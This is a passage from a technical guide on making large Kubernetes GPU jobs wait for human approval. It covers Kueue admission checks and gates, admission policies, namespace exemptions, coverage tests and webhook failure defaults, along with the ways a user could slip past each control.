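A quota also limits only how many GPUs a namespace can request at one time, not how long it uses them. Without asking anyone, a team with a permanent quota of 120 GPUs could use as many GPU-hours in 64 days as the researcher's 512 GPUs would in 15 days.

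## Holding a job in a queue until it is approved

A GPU quota of zero makes a Job wait for an approver, but it can't release GPUs to that Job alone. An admission rule on Jobs can check a particular Job, but can't hold it for the hours or days an approver may need to decide on a 512-GPU run. The API server has to accept or refuse each request at once, and a webhook has only seconds to reply, so the rule can only check for an approval that somebody has already given.

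With Kueue, the API server accepts and stores the Job, but the Job creates no pods until Kueue releases it. Clusters such as Runway's already use this mechanism to make jobs wait for GPUs, and it can also make them wait for a person's approval.

### How Kueue makes a Job wait

Kueue holds a Job by keeping its `suspend` field true. To use Kueue, the researcher adds a label that names a queue:

```yaml
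metadata:
  name: train-large
  namespace: research
  labels:
    kueue.x-k8s.io/queue-name: research-queue
spec:
  suspend: true
  parallelism: 64
  # the rest as before
```

She could leave out `suspend`, because Kueue's mutating webhook sets it when she creates the Job. Kueue then creates a Workload, an object that represents the job in the queue and lists its pods and their resources. Kueue's *Concepts* defines a Workload as the "unit of admission". Admission here means Kueue's decision to start a job, which comes after the API server's admission control, so a Job the API server refuses never reaches the queue. Red Hat's overview of its own build of Kueue gives the same order.

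The queue in the label is a LocalQueue in the `research` namespace. It points to a ClusterQueue, where the administrator sets the GPU quota. Kueue's *Admission* divides the wait into two phases. In the first, Kueue checks whether the ClusterQueue has enough unused quota for the whole job and, if so, reserves 512 GPUs for it. In the second, Kueue waits for the queue's AdmissionChecks, which are further conditions that separate programs evaluate. When every check is `Ready`, Kueue admits the Workload and sets `suspend` to false, and the Job controller creates the 64 pods.

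Kubernetes restarts the `activeDeadlineSeconds` timer when a suspended Job resumes, so time in the queue doesn't reduce the time allowed for the run. If a quota of zero held the Job instead, the wait would count toward the deadline.

### A check for human approval

Kueue includes two AdmissionChecks, according to its *Develop an AdmissionCheck Controller*. One requests machines from the cluster's autoscaler before a job starts, and the other, MultiKueue, sends jobs to other clusters. Neither involves a person, so an organisation that wants human approval has to write its own check. Kueue's developers expected such additions, and their design document, *KEP-993*, gives the example of an administrator who wants to admit jobs according to a weekly budget for each namespace without maintaining a modified copy of Kueue.

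The administrator defines the check and adds it to the ClusterQueue:

```yaml
apiVersion: kueue.x-k8s.io/v1beta2
kind: AdmissionCheck
metadata:
  name: gpu-approval
spec:
  controllerName: example.com/gpu-approval
---
apiVersion: kueue.x-k8s.io/v1beta2
kind: ClusterQueue
metadata:
  name: gpu-pool
spec:
  # quotas as before
  admissionChecksStrategy:
    admissionChecks:
    - name: gpu-approval
```

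`controllerName` identifies the program that evaluates the check. The examples in Kueue's *Admission Check* use API version `v1beta1`, which the September 2026 release candidate for Kueue 0.20 no longer serves.

The approval program marks the AdmissionCheck as active while it can evaluate jobs, and it sets a state for each Workload. The check applies to every Workload in the ClusterQueue, whatever its size, so the program has to apply the threshold itself. It adds up each job's GPUs and immediately passes any job with fewer than 128. For any other job, it looks for a `GpuApproval` record that names the Job.

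An administrator can also limit a check to certain ResourceFlavors, Kueue's term for types of hardware with their own quotas. But a misspelt flavor name could leave the check applying to nothing, and Kueue began to reject updates with this mistake by default only in the 0.20 release candidate. Leaving this setting out is safer for an approval check.

The program could copy an existing design for collecting decisions. Alauda's *Manual Approval Gate for Tekton Pipelines* describes a controller for Tekton, which runs software build and deployment pipelines on Kubernetes. The controller creates an ApprovalTask object for each decision, pauses the pipeline until enough designated people have approved, and records who approved or rejected it. The program could likewise require two approvers for the largest GPU runs.

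### The 512-GPU job in the queue

Suppose that the researcher submits `train-large` at 5 p.m. on a Friday, before anyone has written an approval record. The queue has 512 GPUs free, so Kueue reserves them. The Workload's status then contains:

```yaml
status:
  conditions:
  - type: QuotaReserved
    status: "True"
  admissionChecks:
  - name: gpu-approval
    state: Pending
    message: 512 GPUs requested, no approval record found
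```

In the `Pending` state, the Job exists but has no pods. The program can notify the approvers and use the `message` field to show the researcher what the Job is waiting for. When an approver writes a valid record, the program changes the state to `Ready`. Kueue then starts the Job, and the researcher doesn't have to resubmit it.

If the only qualified approver is away until Monday, the program can set the state to `Retry`. Kueue then releases the 512 GPUs and tries the Workload again later. If an approver refuses the run, the program sets the state to `Rejected`. Kueue releases the GPUs and deactivates the Workload by setting its `spec.active` field to false. The Job stays suspended in the cluster and returns to the queue only if somebody sets that field to true.

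The 0.20 release candidate fixed a bug in which Kueue could mark a Workload as admitted even though a check had rejected it. The release notes don't specify whether such jobs could run, so an administrator on an earlier version should reject a small test job and confirm that it creates no pods.

`Retry` and `Rejected` also work on a job that is already running. If the program changes `Ready` to either state in the third week of training, Kueue evicts the Workload, which suspends the Job and deletes its pods. The team loses the work since its last checkpoint. An AdmissionCheck could therefore enforce a decision to stop a run, which an approval rule in the API server can't do without a new request.

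KEP-993 advises these programs to keep watching a job after they have approved it and to withdraw approval if the check starts to fail. An approval program should withdraw approval if an approver withdraws a record, but not if the record expires.

Kueue can also evict a job to make room for one with higher priority. In the original design, eviction clears the results of the job's checks, so the job has to pass them again before it resumes. The program can set the check to `Ready` immediately if the approval record is still valid, but an approver has to renew the record if it has expired. The administrator therefore doesn't need a separate rule for resumed jobs.

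With MultiKueue, a job could start on another cluster before the managing cluster's own checks, including any custom ones, were `Ready`. Kueue 0.18 fixed this by sending the job only after all the other checks had passed.

### Protecting the check

If a ClusterQueue refers to an AdmissionCheck that doesn't exist, or that its controller hasn't marked as active, Kueue makes the whole queue inactive. No new jobs in the queue can start, even experiments on one GPU. Deleting the AdmissionCheck therefore doesn't let the researcher's unapproved Job through, but it stops everyone else's new work.

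If someone removed the check from the ClusterQueue's list, the Job would no longer need approval, because Kueue updates each Workload's checks to match that list. Only administrators should therefore have permission to edit ClusterQueues. Every ClusterQueue with GPUs should also list the check, or the researcher could choose a queue without it.

If an administrator adds a check later, jobs that Kueue has already admitted keep running, though the check appears as `Pending` in their status. Somebody still has to review the large jobs among them, and the program that sets the check can stop a job by changing it to `Rejected`.

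A check's state is stored in the Workload's status, so anyone who can write that status can set the check to `Ready`. The researcher's permission to edit her Job normally also covers the `suspend` field, so she could try to start the Job herself. Kueue should suspend the Job again when it finds no admitted Workload, but some pods might start first. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can prevent this by allowing only Kueue's service account to change `suspend` from true to false.

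Preventing self-approval also requires an admission rule, because the approval program reads the stored Job and Workload, which don't normally contain the username from the original request. The rule can require the researcher to put her own username in an annotation when she creates the Job, and reject later changes to that annotation. The program can then compare the annotation with the submitter and approver in the record.

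### The cost of reserving GPUs during a review

Kueue reserves quota before it runs the checks. If the researcher's Job keeps its reservation from 5 p.m. on Friday until an approver arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, 512 GPUs could stand idle for 64 hours. That is 32,768 GPU-hours, enough to run a 64-GPU job for three weeks.

Jobs waiting for approval can also block the jobs behind them. According to KEP-993, Kueue lets jobs reach the checks only if they would all fit in the quota together, because otherwise many jobs could repeatedly gain and lose their reservations. In a queue with 1,024 GPUs, two unapproved jobs of 512 GPUs each would hold up every other job, even if the queue normally lets smaller jobs overtake larger ones.

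Priorities could make this worse, because Kueue might stop lower-priority jobs to free GPUs for a run that an approver later rejects. KEP-993 proposed a setting that would delay such evictions until a check had passed, but Kueue's current description of AdmissionChecks doesn't list it. Administrators who use priorities should test whether Kueue evicts jobs for unapproved runs before they add an approval check.

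An advantage of reserving first is that approvers review only jobs that could start straight away, so their decisions are recent when the runs begin. This works well if a review takes a few minutes. For longer reviews, the program could set `Retry` after ten minutes without a decision. But each new attempt would reserve the GPUs for another ten minutes, and even after approval the Job might have to wait for quota again.

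### The admission gate

A newer feature lets a job wait without reserving anything. Kueue introduced the admission gate in version 0.17, released in March 2026, and its documentation now describes the feature as beta and enabled by default. The researcher adds an annotation to her Job:

```yaml
metadata:
  annotations:
    kueue.x-k8s.io/admission-gated-by: example.com/gpu-approval
```

While this annotation has a value, the Job can't enter the quota reservation phase. The Job could wait all weekend while other jobs used the 512 GPUs. The value can list several gates, separated by commas, so a safety team and a budget team could each have one. According to Kueue's *Labels and Annotations*, users can add gates only when creating the Job and can only remove them afterwards.

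That restriction doesn't say who may remove a gate, and the researcher can edit her own Job. She could also submit it without a gate. The administrator can prevent both by adding these lines to the ValidatingAdmissionPolicy that calculates `variables.gpus`:

```yaml
  variables:
  - name: gated
    expression: >-
      'example.com/gpu-approval' in object.metadata
      .?annotations[?'kueue.x-k8s.io/admission-gated-by']
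      .orValue('').split(',')
  - name: wasGated
    expression: >-
      request.operation == 'UPDATE' &&
      'example.com/gpu-approval' in oldObject.metadata
      .?annotations[?'kueue.x-k8s.io/admission-gated-by']
      .orValue('').split(',')
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      request.operation != 'CREATE' ||
      variables.gpus < 128 || variables.gated
    message: Jobs of 128 GPUs or more need the example.com/gpu-approval gate.
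  - expression: >-
      !variables.wasGated || variables.gated || request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:gpu-approvals:approval-program'
    message: Only the approval program may remove this gate.
```

These lines replace the test for an `approved-by` annotation, which would reject the Job before anyone could review it. The policy must also reject any update that raises an ungated Job from below 128 GPUs to 128 or more, since nobody can add the gate at that point. The researcher would have to submit the larger Job as a new one.

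The gate and the AdmissionCheck work best together. The gate holds the Job until an approver writes the record. The approval program then removes the gate, and the Job waits for 512 GPUs like any other Job. That wait could last another week, during which the record might expire or the approver might change their mind. Nobody can put the gate back, but the AdmissionCheck examines the record again as soon as Kueue has reserved the GPUs. This check takes seconds, so it wastes little GPU time.

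The gate is new, and bugs in it are still being found. In August 2026, Kueue 0.19.1 fixed a timing error that affected LeaderWorkerSets, objects that run groups of cooperating pods. If a user changed the queue and the gate at almost the same time, the job could enter the queue without its gate.

### Jobs without a queue label

By default, Kueue ignores a Job that has no `kueue.x-k8s.io/queue-name` label. If the researcher deletes the label from her file, Kueue doesn't suspend the Job or create a Workload, and the 64 pods start as soon as machines are free. The AdmissionCheck never runs, and the gate annotation has no effect. Kueue's documentation describes several ways for administrators to bring such jobs under Kueue's management.

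The least disruptive option is a default LocalQueue. If a namespace has one, Kueue sets it as the queue label on any job submitted without one, and the job waits as if the researcher had labelled it. But an administrator has to create a default queue in every namespace.

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can instead refuse unlabelled jobs, which gives the researcher an immediate error. The example in Kueue's *Setup a Job Admission Policy* covers only Jobs and JobSets in namespaces with the label `kueue-managed: "true"`, so the administrator would have to add RayJobs and other types. The example also exempts any Job that belongs to a JobSet, because Kueue holds the JobSet. It identifies these Jobs by their owner reference alone, so a stricter policy would also check for the JobSet controller's account, just as the rule on pods checks for the Job controller's account.

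Kueue itself had a similar weakness. It ignored an object whose owner reference named a job it managed, even if the unique identifier in the reference didn't match that job's. The 0.20 release candidate fixes this. It also stops users from removing the queue label from a running RayJob, which previously took the job out of Kueue's control while its pods kept running.

The strictest option is to set `manageJobsWithoutQueueName` to true. Kueue then also suspends jobs that have no queue label, and cannot admit them until someone assigns them a queue. Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName* explains that the setting applies by default to every namespace except `kube-system` and `kueue-system`. Researchers should not have permission to create workloads in those two namespaces.

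Administrators can change which namespaces Kueue manages with `managedJobsNamespaceSelector`. Kueue's *Opt-in Namespace Management* describes a setup in which Kueue manages only namespaces that an administrator has labelled. Since version 0.15, Kueue has by default ignored all jobs in other namespaces, even jobs with a queue label. The page presents this setup as protection against quota bypass, but a namespace that an administrator forgot to label has the same approval gap as one without a ResourceQuota. The default selector is safer because it covers every new namespace automatically.

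These settings work only for workload types that Kueue supports and the administrator has enabled. Plain pods need their own integration because they have no `suspend` field. Kueue holds them with scheduling gates, which prevent the Kubernetes scheduler from assigning a pod to a machine. Without the pod integration, the cluster still depends on the admission rule on pods.

### Workloads that understate a job's size

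The approval program reads a job's size from its Workload, so a Workload that understates the size could let a large run through. Before the 0.20 release candidate, a user could create a Workload in advance and attach a Job to it, and Kueue could accept the pair even if the Job's pods requested devices through dynamic resource allocation (DRA) claims that the Workload omitted. A program that counted only the GPUs in the Workload would have undercounted them. Kueue's support for DRA became beta in version 0.18. If an administrator turns it off, Kueue now rejects jobs with DRA claims by default, because it would otherwise leave their devices out of the quota.

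A job can also grow after Kueue has admitted it. This happened with LeaderWorkerSets, which teams commonly use to serve models too large for one machine. Kueue's *Run LeaderWorkerSet* explains that Kueue treats each group of pods as a unit with its own Workload. Users could increase the number of pods per group after admission, and the additional pods ran without any quota. An approval check would also have missed these pods, because it would have approved each group at its original size.

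Version 0.19.1 fixed this by making the group size immutable while Kueue manages the LeaderWorkerSet. To change the size, a user has to recreate the object, which sends it through the queue and its checks again. Administrators can switch the fix off, but according to the release notes, this restores the bypass. Together AI's *kueue on gpu clusters*, a guide for customers who rent GPU clusters, specifies version 0.18.3, so anyone who follows it should check whether that version contains the fix.

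Users can still change the number of groups, because each new group gets its own Workload and has to pass the checks. But a program that compares each Workload with the threshold would treat a LeaderWorkerSet with eight groups of 64 GPUs as eight small jobs. The program should add up the GPUs across all the LeaderWorkerSet's Workloads and require approval for the total of 512. It can find these Workloads by an annotation that contains the owner's name.

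## Which requests a rule is asked about

An approval rule can count GPUs and check the approval record correctly but still let a large run through, because the API server evaluates the rule only for requests that its configuration selects. Any other request passes as if the rule had accepted it. The API server doesn't normally log that it skipped a rule, according to *KEP-3716* (2023), the Kubernetes design document for one of the selection settings. If the rule in the example cluster has never refused a Deployment, every large Deployment may have had approval, or the rule may not cover Deployments.

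### How the API server selects requests

ValidatingAdmissionPolicies and webhooks select requests with almost the same settings. The approval policy starts with this list:

```yaml
resourceRules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  apiVersions: ["v1"]
  operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
```

An API group is a family of related object types. Jobs belong to `batch`, Deployments to `apps` and JobSets to `jobset.x-k8s.io`. Pods belong to the core group, which administrators write as an empty string. The policy therefore doesn't apply if the researcher creates her 64 pods by hand, runs them in a Deployment, or uses a job type somebody installed last week. The list can have several entries, and a request has to match only one.

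The entry for `jobs` doesn't cover a Job's subresources, which are parts of an object that have their own address and permissions. Even the wildcard `*` covers every resource but no subresources, so an administrator who wants both has to write `*/*`. Kueue stores the result of an approval check in the Workload's status, so a policy to protect that result has to list the `workloads/status` subresource.

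The possible operations are `CREATE`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `CONNECT`. Patching an existing object counts as an update, and opening a shell in a running container counts as a connect. The approval rule doesn't need `DELETE`, since deleting a Job only frees GPUs, but a rule that protects GPU quotas does, because deleting a quota can remove a namespace's only limit. Gatekeeper's *Customizing Admission Behavior* explains that an administrator has to add `DELETE` to the webhook before Gatekeeper can check deletions. Gatekeeper's audit can't find an improper deletion afterwards, because the object no longer exists.

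A namespace selector matches against the labels of the object's namespace, regardless of which namespace the requester's account is in. For example, the Job controller's account is in `kube-system`, but the pods it creates for the researcher are in `research`, so an exemption for `kube-system` doesn't apply to them.

Administrators can apply a rule to every namespace except those with a certain label, or only to those with the label. Cisco's *The dark side of Kubernetes admission webhooks* (2021) describes covering only labelled namespaces as safer, because a faulty webhook then can't block a namespace that somebody forgot to exempt. But if an approval rule covered only labelled namespaces and an administrator forgot to label one, a whole team could start large jobs without approval. An approval rule should therefore cover every namespace by default.

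An object selector limits a rule to requests whose objects have certain labels. Users could skip the rule by setting a label, so Kubernetes' *MatchResources* recommends using an object selector only for rules that users opt into. An approval rule shouldn't have one, because it isn't optional.

Match conditions are CEL expressions, and the API server evaluates the rule only if all of them are true. KEP-3716 warns against conditions that depend on labels, unless something else controls who may set those labels. A condition based on what an object requests is safer. For example, a rule on GPU pods can skip pods that request no GPUs or other devices, because Kubernetes won't assign them any.

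In one of Kubernetes' examples, requests from users with an emergency permission called `breakglass` skip a webhook. If an approval rule had this condition, anyone with the permission could start a job of any size without an approval record. An administrator whose role allows every action would have the permission even if nobody had granted it by name.

A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy has two more settings that can narrow its coverage. Its `excludeResourceRules` take precedence over its `resourceRules`, and its binding can have its own selectors. An auditor who reads only the policy might conclude that it covers Jobs in the whole cluster when its binding limits it to a single test namespace.

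### One job type in two API versions

Suppose a team installs an add-on with a new job type, `TrainingRun`, which the API server offers in two versions, `v1beta1` and `v1`. Both versions represent the same stored object, though their fields may differ. An administrator writes an approval rule for `v1`. A researcher then submits an old file that specifies `v1beta1`.

When a request uses a different API version from the `v1` named in a rule, the `matchPolicy` setting determines whether the rule applies. With `Exact`, the API server skips the rule. With `Equivalent`, it converts the object to `v1` and evaluates the rule on the result. `Equivalent` is the default for both webhooks and ValidatingAdmissionPolicies, and an approval rule should keep it.

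Some configurations use `Exact` but select every version with a wildcard. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* shows this combination in the webhook configuration for version 3.17. The API server then sends Gatekeeper requests in every version without converting them. If `v1beta1` called the number of pods `workers` and `v1` called it `replicas`, a Rego rule that read only `replicas` would find no number in the researcher's old file and accept her run.

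`Equivalent` stops working once the API server no longer offers the version named in the rule. Kubernetes used to offer Deployments in both `extensions/v1beta1` and `apps/v1`, but version 1.16 removed the older one. A webhook rule that names only `extensions/v1beta1` has matched no Deployments since then. Administrators should write rules for the stable version of a type and check them before an upgrade removes an older version.

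### Scaling after approval

If the approval policy listed only `CREATE`, the API server would skip it when the researcher enlarged an approved Job. Also listing `UPDATE` solves this for Jobs, because Kubernetes has no separate request for scaling them.

Deployments do have a separate request for scaling. Suppose an inference service runs 8 pods with 8 GPUs each, and the administrator has added Deployments to the approval rule for both `CREATE` and `UPDATE`. When somebody enlarges the service with `kubectl scale`, the request goes to the subresource `deployments/scale`, which the rule's `deployments` entry doesn't cover. The service could grow from 64 GPUs to 512 without a check. Kubernetes' automatic scaler uses the same subresource, so this could happen without anyone typing a command.

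Adding `deployments/scale` to the existing rule isn't enough. A scaling request contains a Scale object, which includes the number of pods but not the pod template, so the rule can't calculate the number of GPUs. Kyverno's *Restrict Scale* policy, which only limits the number of pods, has separate rules for creating and scaling a Deployment. An approval rule could use the same structure.

Kyverno or Gatekeeper can get an exact GPU count by looking up the Deployment that the request would scale. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy can't look it up, but it could reject requests to scale any Deployment in `research` beyond 15 pods. On machines with 8 GPUs each, 15 pods can hold at most 120 GPUs. This limit would also block a web service with 16 pods and no GPUs, so it suits only namespaces used mainly for GPU work.

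Custom types may have a scale subresource too. Administrators can find out from the `subresources` field in the type's definition.

### A rule on jobs and a rule on pods

A rule on known job types misses any type installed later, so the cluster also needs a rule on GPU pods as a backstop. Selecting every type with a wildcard wouldn't replace the pod rule, because the job-type rule would have no formula for the size of a new type of job.

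In the example cluster, the pod rule could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: gpu-pods.example.com
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: gpus-or-claims
    expression: >-
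      object.spec.?resourceClaims.hasValue() ||
      (object.spec.containers +
      object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])).exists(c,
      c.?resources.?limits[?'nvidia.com/gpu'].hasValue())
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:kube-system:job-controller'
    reason: Forbidden
    message: GPU pods must belong to a Job.
```

This policy needs a binding, like the one on Jobs. Its match condition selects pods that request `nvidia.com/gpu` or have any device claim, and an administrator would have to add any other GPU resource names the cluster uses. The policy then accepts a selected pod only if the Job controller created it. Matching only `CREATE` requests is enough because users can't add GPUs to an existing pod.

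The rule on Jobs still has to check the total size and the approver, while the rule on pods covers workloads that the Job rule misses. If the researcher creates a GPU pod by hand, the API server refuses it because the request has her username. If she submits a Deployment or a `TrainingRun` whose controller creates pods directly, the API server accepts the object but refuses its GPU pods, which may confuse her but prevents an unapproved run from starting.

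The pod rule doesn't catch a new job type that creates ordinary Jobs. Like a JobSet, a large `TrainingRun` could consist of Jobs that are each below the threshold, and the Job controller would create their pods under its usual account. To catch these Jobs, the administrator can add a condition to the Job rule that refuses any GPU Job whose parent is a type the rule has no formula for. The rule can check this because controllers normally record the parent object in the Job's owner reference.

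A Deployment creates its pods through an intermediate object called a ReplicaSet, so to allow GPU Deployments in `research`, the administrator would add the ReplicaSet controller's account to the pod rule. The same controller creates pods for ReplicaSets that users create directly, so the cluster would then need size rules for both Deployments and ReplicaSets, including their scale subresources. In general, once the pod rule allows a controller's account, it no longer limits how large that controller's workloads can grow.

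### Exempt namespaces

Operators commonly exempt some namespaces from admission rules so that a mistake can't disable the cluster. Cisco warns that a single failed webhook request can prevent Kubernetes' own components from starting, and recommends always excluding `kube-system`, where most of them run. The Kubernetes project gives similar advice and also recommends excluding the policy service's own namespace. If two policy services check each other's pods and both go down, neither can start again.

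The reasons for an exemption can also be organisational. *docs*, a proposed documentation change in a US Defense Department code repository, explains why its platform exempts two namespaces from Gatekeeper. The platform's team doesn't control the security of `kube-system`, which belongs to the Kubernetes distribution and exists before Gatekeeper does. The team exempts `gatekeeper-system` because a policy could otherwise block an upgrade that fixes a bug in Gatekeeper.

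These reasons are much weaker for a rule that applies only to GPU workloads. The cluster's name service and Gatekeeper's pods request no GPUs, so the match condition in the pod rule already skips them. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy for GPU approval therefore usually needs no namespace exemptions. But Gatekeeper typically uses one webhook for all its rules, so exempting a namespace from that webhook because of a strict security rule also turns off GPU approval there.

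An operator may also have exemptions that nobody in the organisation wrote. According to the security advisory *RHSA 2025:3053* (2025), Red Hat's version of Gatekeeper has exempted several groups of namespaces by default since version 3.15, including all those whose names start with `kube-` or `openshift-`. Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Gatekeeper operator overview* describes a setting, `disableDefaultMatches`, that turns these defaults off. A name pattern also covers namespaces that don't exist yet, so anyone allowed to create a namespace with a matching name can, in effect, create an exemption.

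Exempting a namespace by its exact name is safer than by an ordinary label. Kubernetes gives every namespace a label, `kubernetes.io/metadata.name`, that always contains its name. Kubernetes' *KEP-5793*, the design document for policies stored in files, uses it to exempt `kube-system` in an example binding:

```yaml
matchResources:
  namespaceSelector:
    matchExpressions:
    - key: kubernetes.io/metadata.name
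      operator: NotIn
      values: ["kube-system"]
```

Editing the labels on `research` can't extend this exemption to it. Someone who can edit the binding could still add `research` to its list, and no webhook can stop them, because Kubernetes doesn't send changes to admission configuration to webhooks. A policy stored in a file on the API server's disk can refuse such changes. But it can't use parameter objects, so it couldn't read the list of approved jobs, which makes it more useful for protecting the approval rule than for replacing it.

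For each exempt namespace, an auditor should check who can create workloads there and whether any GPU pods are running. Researchers should have no permission to create anything in an exempt namespace. A ResourceQuota of zero GPUs adds a second barrier, because the API server enforces it despite the exemption. The namespace's ordinary pods request no GPUs, so they can still start.

### Gatekeeper's exemption label

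An administrator can exempt a namespace from Gatekeeper by giving it the label `admission.gatekeeper.sh/ignore`. The webhook's namespace selector excludes any namespace with this label, so the API server doesn't call Gatekeeper for objects there. The label's value has no effect, so administrators can use it to record the reason for the exemption.

Without further protection, anyone who could edit a namespace's labels could exempt everything in it. Teams might have this permission so they can add labels for cost reports, for example. Gatekeeper therefore has a second webhook, which checks requests that change namespaces. Gatekeeper's *Exempting Namespaces* explains that a namespace can have the exemption label only if an administrator has also named it in the `--exempt-namespace` setting of Gatekeeper's own pods. A user who can edit `research` but not Gatekeeper's settings can't exempt it.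 Unlike the main webhook, the second one refuses changes by default when Gatekeeper is unavailable.

To withdraw an exemption, an administrator must remove the namespace from the settings and also remove its exemption label. Google Cloud's *Exclude namespaces from Policy Controller* notes that Google's version of Gatekeeper leaves the label in place. Until the label is removed, the API server keeps skipping the webhook, because the webhook's selector depends on it. An auditor should compare the labels in the cluster with the list of approved exemptions.

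Gatekeeper still audits labelled namespaces, so it could report an unapproved 512-GPU Job in one of them after the Job had started. An administrator can also exempt namespaces through Gatekeeper's Config object, which lists the processes that should ignore each namespace. An entry of `*` covers all processes, including the audit and any that Gatekeeper adds in future.

Exempting a namespace this way also stops Gatekeeper from copying objects out of it. If an administrator exempted `gpu-approvals`, Gatekeeper would no longer find the approval records there and would refuse approved jobs.

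### Testing coverage

A coverage test has to include every type of object that can create pods, so the administrator first needs a list of those types. `kubectl api-resources` lists the types in the cluster but doesn't show which of them create pods. Permissions are a better guide, because a controller can't create pods through the API server unless its account has permission. The administrator can list every account that is allowed to create pods or Jobs and trace each one to the types it serves.

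The inventory may turn up types that are easy to overlook. A CronJob creates Jobs on a schedule. The Job rule covers those Jobs, but the requests to create them come under the username of the CronJob controller. A DaemonSet runs one pod on every suitable machine and has no field for the number of pods. If its template requested 8 GPUs, it would use 512 GPUs in a cluster with 64 suitable machines, and 8 more for each suitable machine the company added.

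For each type, the administrator can submit an oversized, unapproved example as a server-side dry run:

```
kubectl create --dry-run=server --namespace research -f train-large.yaml
```

The test should run in the real `research` namespace, because a test namespace may have different labels. It should use an account with a researcher's permissions, because an administrator's account may be exempt. After any change to a webhook's configuration, the test should wait a few seconds for the change to take effect.

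If a webhook doesn't declare that it is safe to use in dry runs, the API server rejects the dry-run request without contacting the webhook. The tester should therefore confirm that the approval rule caused a rejection by checking that the error contains the rule's own message.

A dry run also can't test the later steps, because no controller acts on an object that the API server hasn't stored. For types that the Job rule doesn't cover, the administrator has to create a small real workload and look at its pods. With the two policies in the example cluster, the results should be:

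| Test in `research` | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Dry run of the 512-GPU Job, unapproved | The Job rule refuses it |
| Dry run that raises a suspended Job from 15 pods to 64 | The Job rule refuses the change |
| Dry run of a single pod with one GPU | The pod rule refuses it |
| Real Deployment with one GPU pod | The API server accepts the Deployment, and the pod rule refuses its pod |
| Real `TrainingRun` with one GPU pod, created directly by its controller | The API server accepts the `TrainingRun`, and the pod rule refuses its pod |
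| Dry run of a pod without GPUs or device claims | The API server accepts it |

The administrator should repeat these tests after every upgrade of Kubernetes, the policy service or an add-on that defines job types. The Kubernetes project recommends testing webhooks in a staging cluster before each minor upgrade, because even stable object types can change. Since version 1.37, for example, the API server by default no longer calls webhooks for certain authentication and authorisation requests. This doesn't affect GPU approval, but it shows that an upgrade can change which requests a rule covers even when nobody has edited the rule.

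Gatekeeper's own upgrades can have the same effect. According to Gatekeeper's *Releases*, version 3.20 added the newer `pods/resize` subresource to the requests its webhooks cover. Gatekeeper can also generate ValidatingAdmissionPolicies from rules written in CEL, and from version 3.22 these policies inherit Gatekeeper's namespace exemptions by default. Upgrading could therefore remove the approval check from a namespace that was exempt from the webhook but not from the generated policy.

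Between upgrades, a program could submit the unapproved 512-GPU Job as a dry run every day and alert the administrators if the API server accepts it. The API server's count of webhook refusals is less informative, because it stays at zero both when nobody submits a large job and when the webhook doesn't cover the jobs people submit.

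## What happens when the rule cannot be evaluated

A request can match a rule and still go unchecked. Suppose the researcher submits her unapproved 512-GPU Job while all of Gatekeeper's pods are restarting. The API server calls the policy service but gets no response. One field in the webhook's configuration determines whether the API server then accepts her Job, and Gatekeeper and Kyverno set that field differently by default.

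### Failures and refusals

When a policy service answers with `allowed` set to `false`, the API server refuses the Job, whatever the webhook's other settings are. A failure means that the API server has no usable answer, which can happen in several ways:

- The API server can't connect, perhaps because the service's pods have stopped.
- The answer doesn't arrive before the webhook's timeout.
- The service's certificate has expired, or the API server doesn't trust it.
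- The service returns a server error, or a response that isn't a valid AdmissionReview for this request.

A rule that depends on other systems has more ways to fail. Cisco lists slow external dependencies among the causes of webhook failure. An approval rule that looks up a manager's sign-off in a ticketing system, for example, also stops working when the ticketing system does.

The researcher may get an error both when the rule refuses a job and when the call to the webhook fails. A refusal includes the rule's own message, while a failed call produces a message about calling the webhook. Administrators can tell the two apart using the `apiserver_admission_webhook_rejection_count` counter. According to the Kubernetes documentation, its `error_type` label is `no_error` for a refusal and `calling_webhook_error` when the API server rejects a request because the call failed.

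The API server's failure settings don't help when a webhook returns a wrong decision, because the API server can't detect the mistake. For example, a new Constraint takes time to reach all of Gatekeeper's pods, and Gatekeeper's documentation warns that this may take longer with more pods. Until the Constraint reaches every pod, one pod might accept a Job that another would refuse.

### The failure policy and its defaults

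The `failurePolicy` field determines what the API server does when a call to the webhook fails, and it has two possible values. With `Ignore`, the webhook fails open, and the API server continues as if the webhook had accepted the Job. With `Fail`, the webhook fails closed, and the API server rejects the Job.

Kubernetes uses `Fail` if an administrator omits the `failurePolicy` field, and Kyverno's *Installation* gives the same default for its webhooks. Gatekeeper's documentation for version 3.17 gives `Ignore` as the default. Chainguard's *gatekeeper*, a 2026 copy of the installation settings, has the same value. The copy also lists `pods/resize`, which Gatekeeper added in version 3.20, so `Ignore` was still the default at least three releases after 3.17.

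| | If the rule can't be evaluated | Timeout | Pods that answer webhook calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes webhook | `Fail` | 10 seconds | the operator decides |
| Gatekeeper | `Ignore` | 3 seconds | 3 |
| Kyverno | `Fail` | 10 seconds | 1 |
| ValidatingAdmissionPolicy | `Fail` | no network call | none |

With Gatekeeper's default settings, the API server therefore admits Jobs without checking the approval rule whenever Gatekeeper is down. Setting `enforcementAction: deny` in the Constraint doesn't change this, because it applies only when Gatekeeper has evaluated the Job.

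Administrators can set a webhook's timeout to between 1 and 30 seconds. Kubernetes recommends short timeouts because every matching request has to wait for the webhook. But if the webhook fails open, a shorter timeout also lets more requests through unchecked. In *validatingWebhookTimeoutSeconds might be set too low for larger workloads*, a user of Big Bang, a US Defense Department software platform, reports that Gatekeeper's 3-second limit expired perhaps 30% of the time during deployments. The installations failed, so the user raised the limit to 15 seconds. If the webhook had been set to `Ignore`, the installations would have succeeded, and people might not have noticed that Gatekeeper wasn't checking some of the requests.

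A wait of 10 or 15 seconds at submission hardly matters for a training run that will last weeks. The timeout should still be shorter than the API server's limit for the whole request. Otherwise, according to Gatekeeper's documentation, the request times out before the failure policy applies, so it fails even under `Ignore`.

### Errors inside the API server

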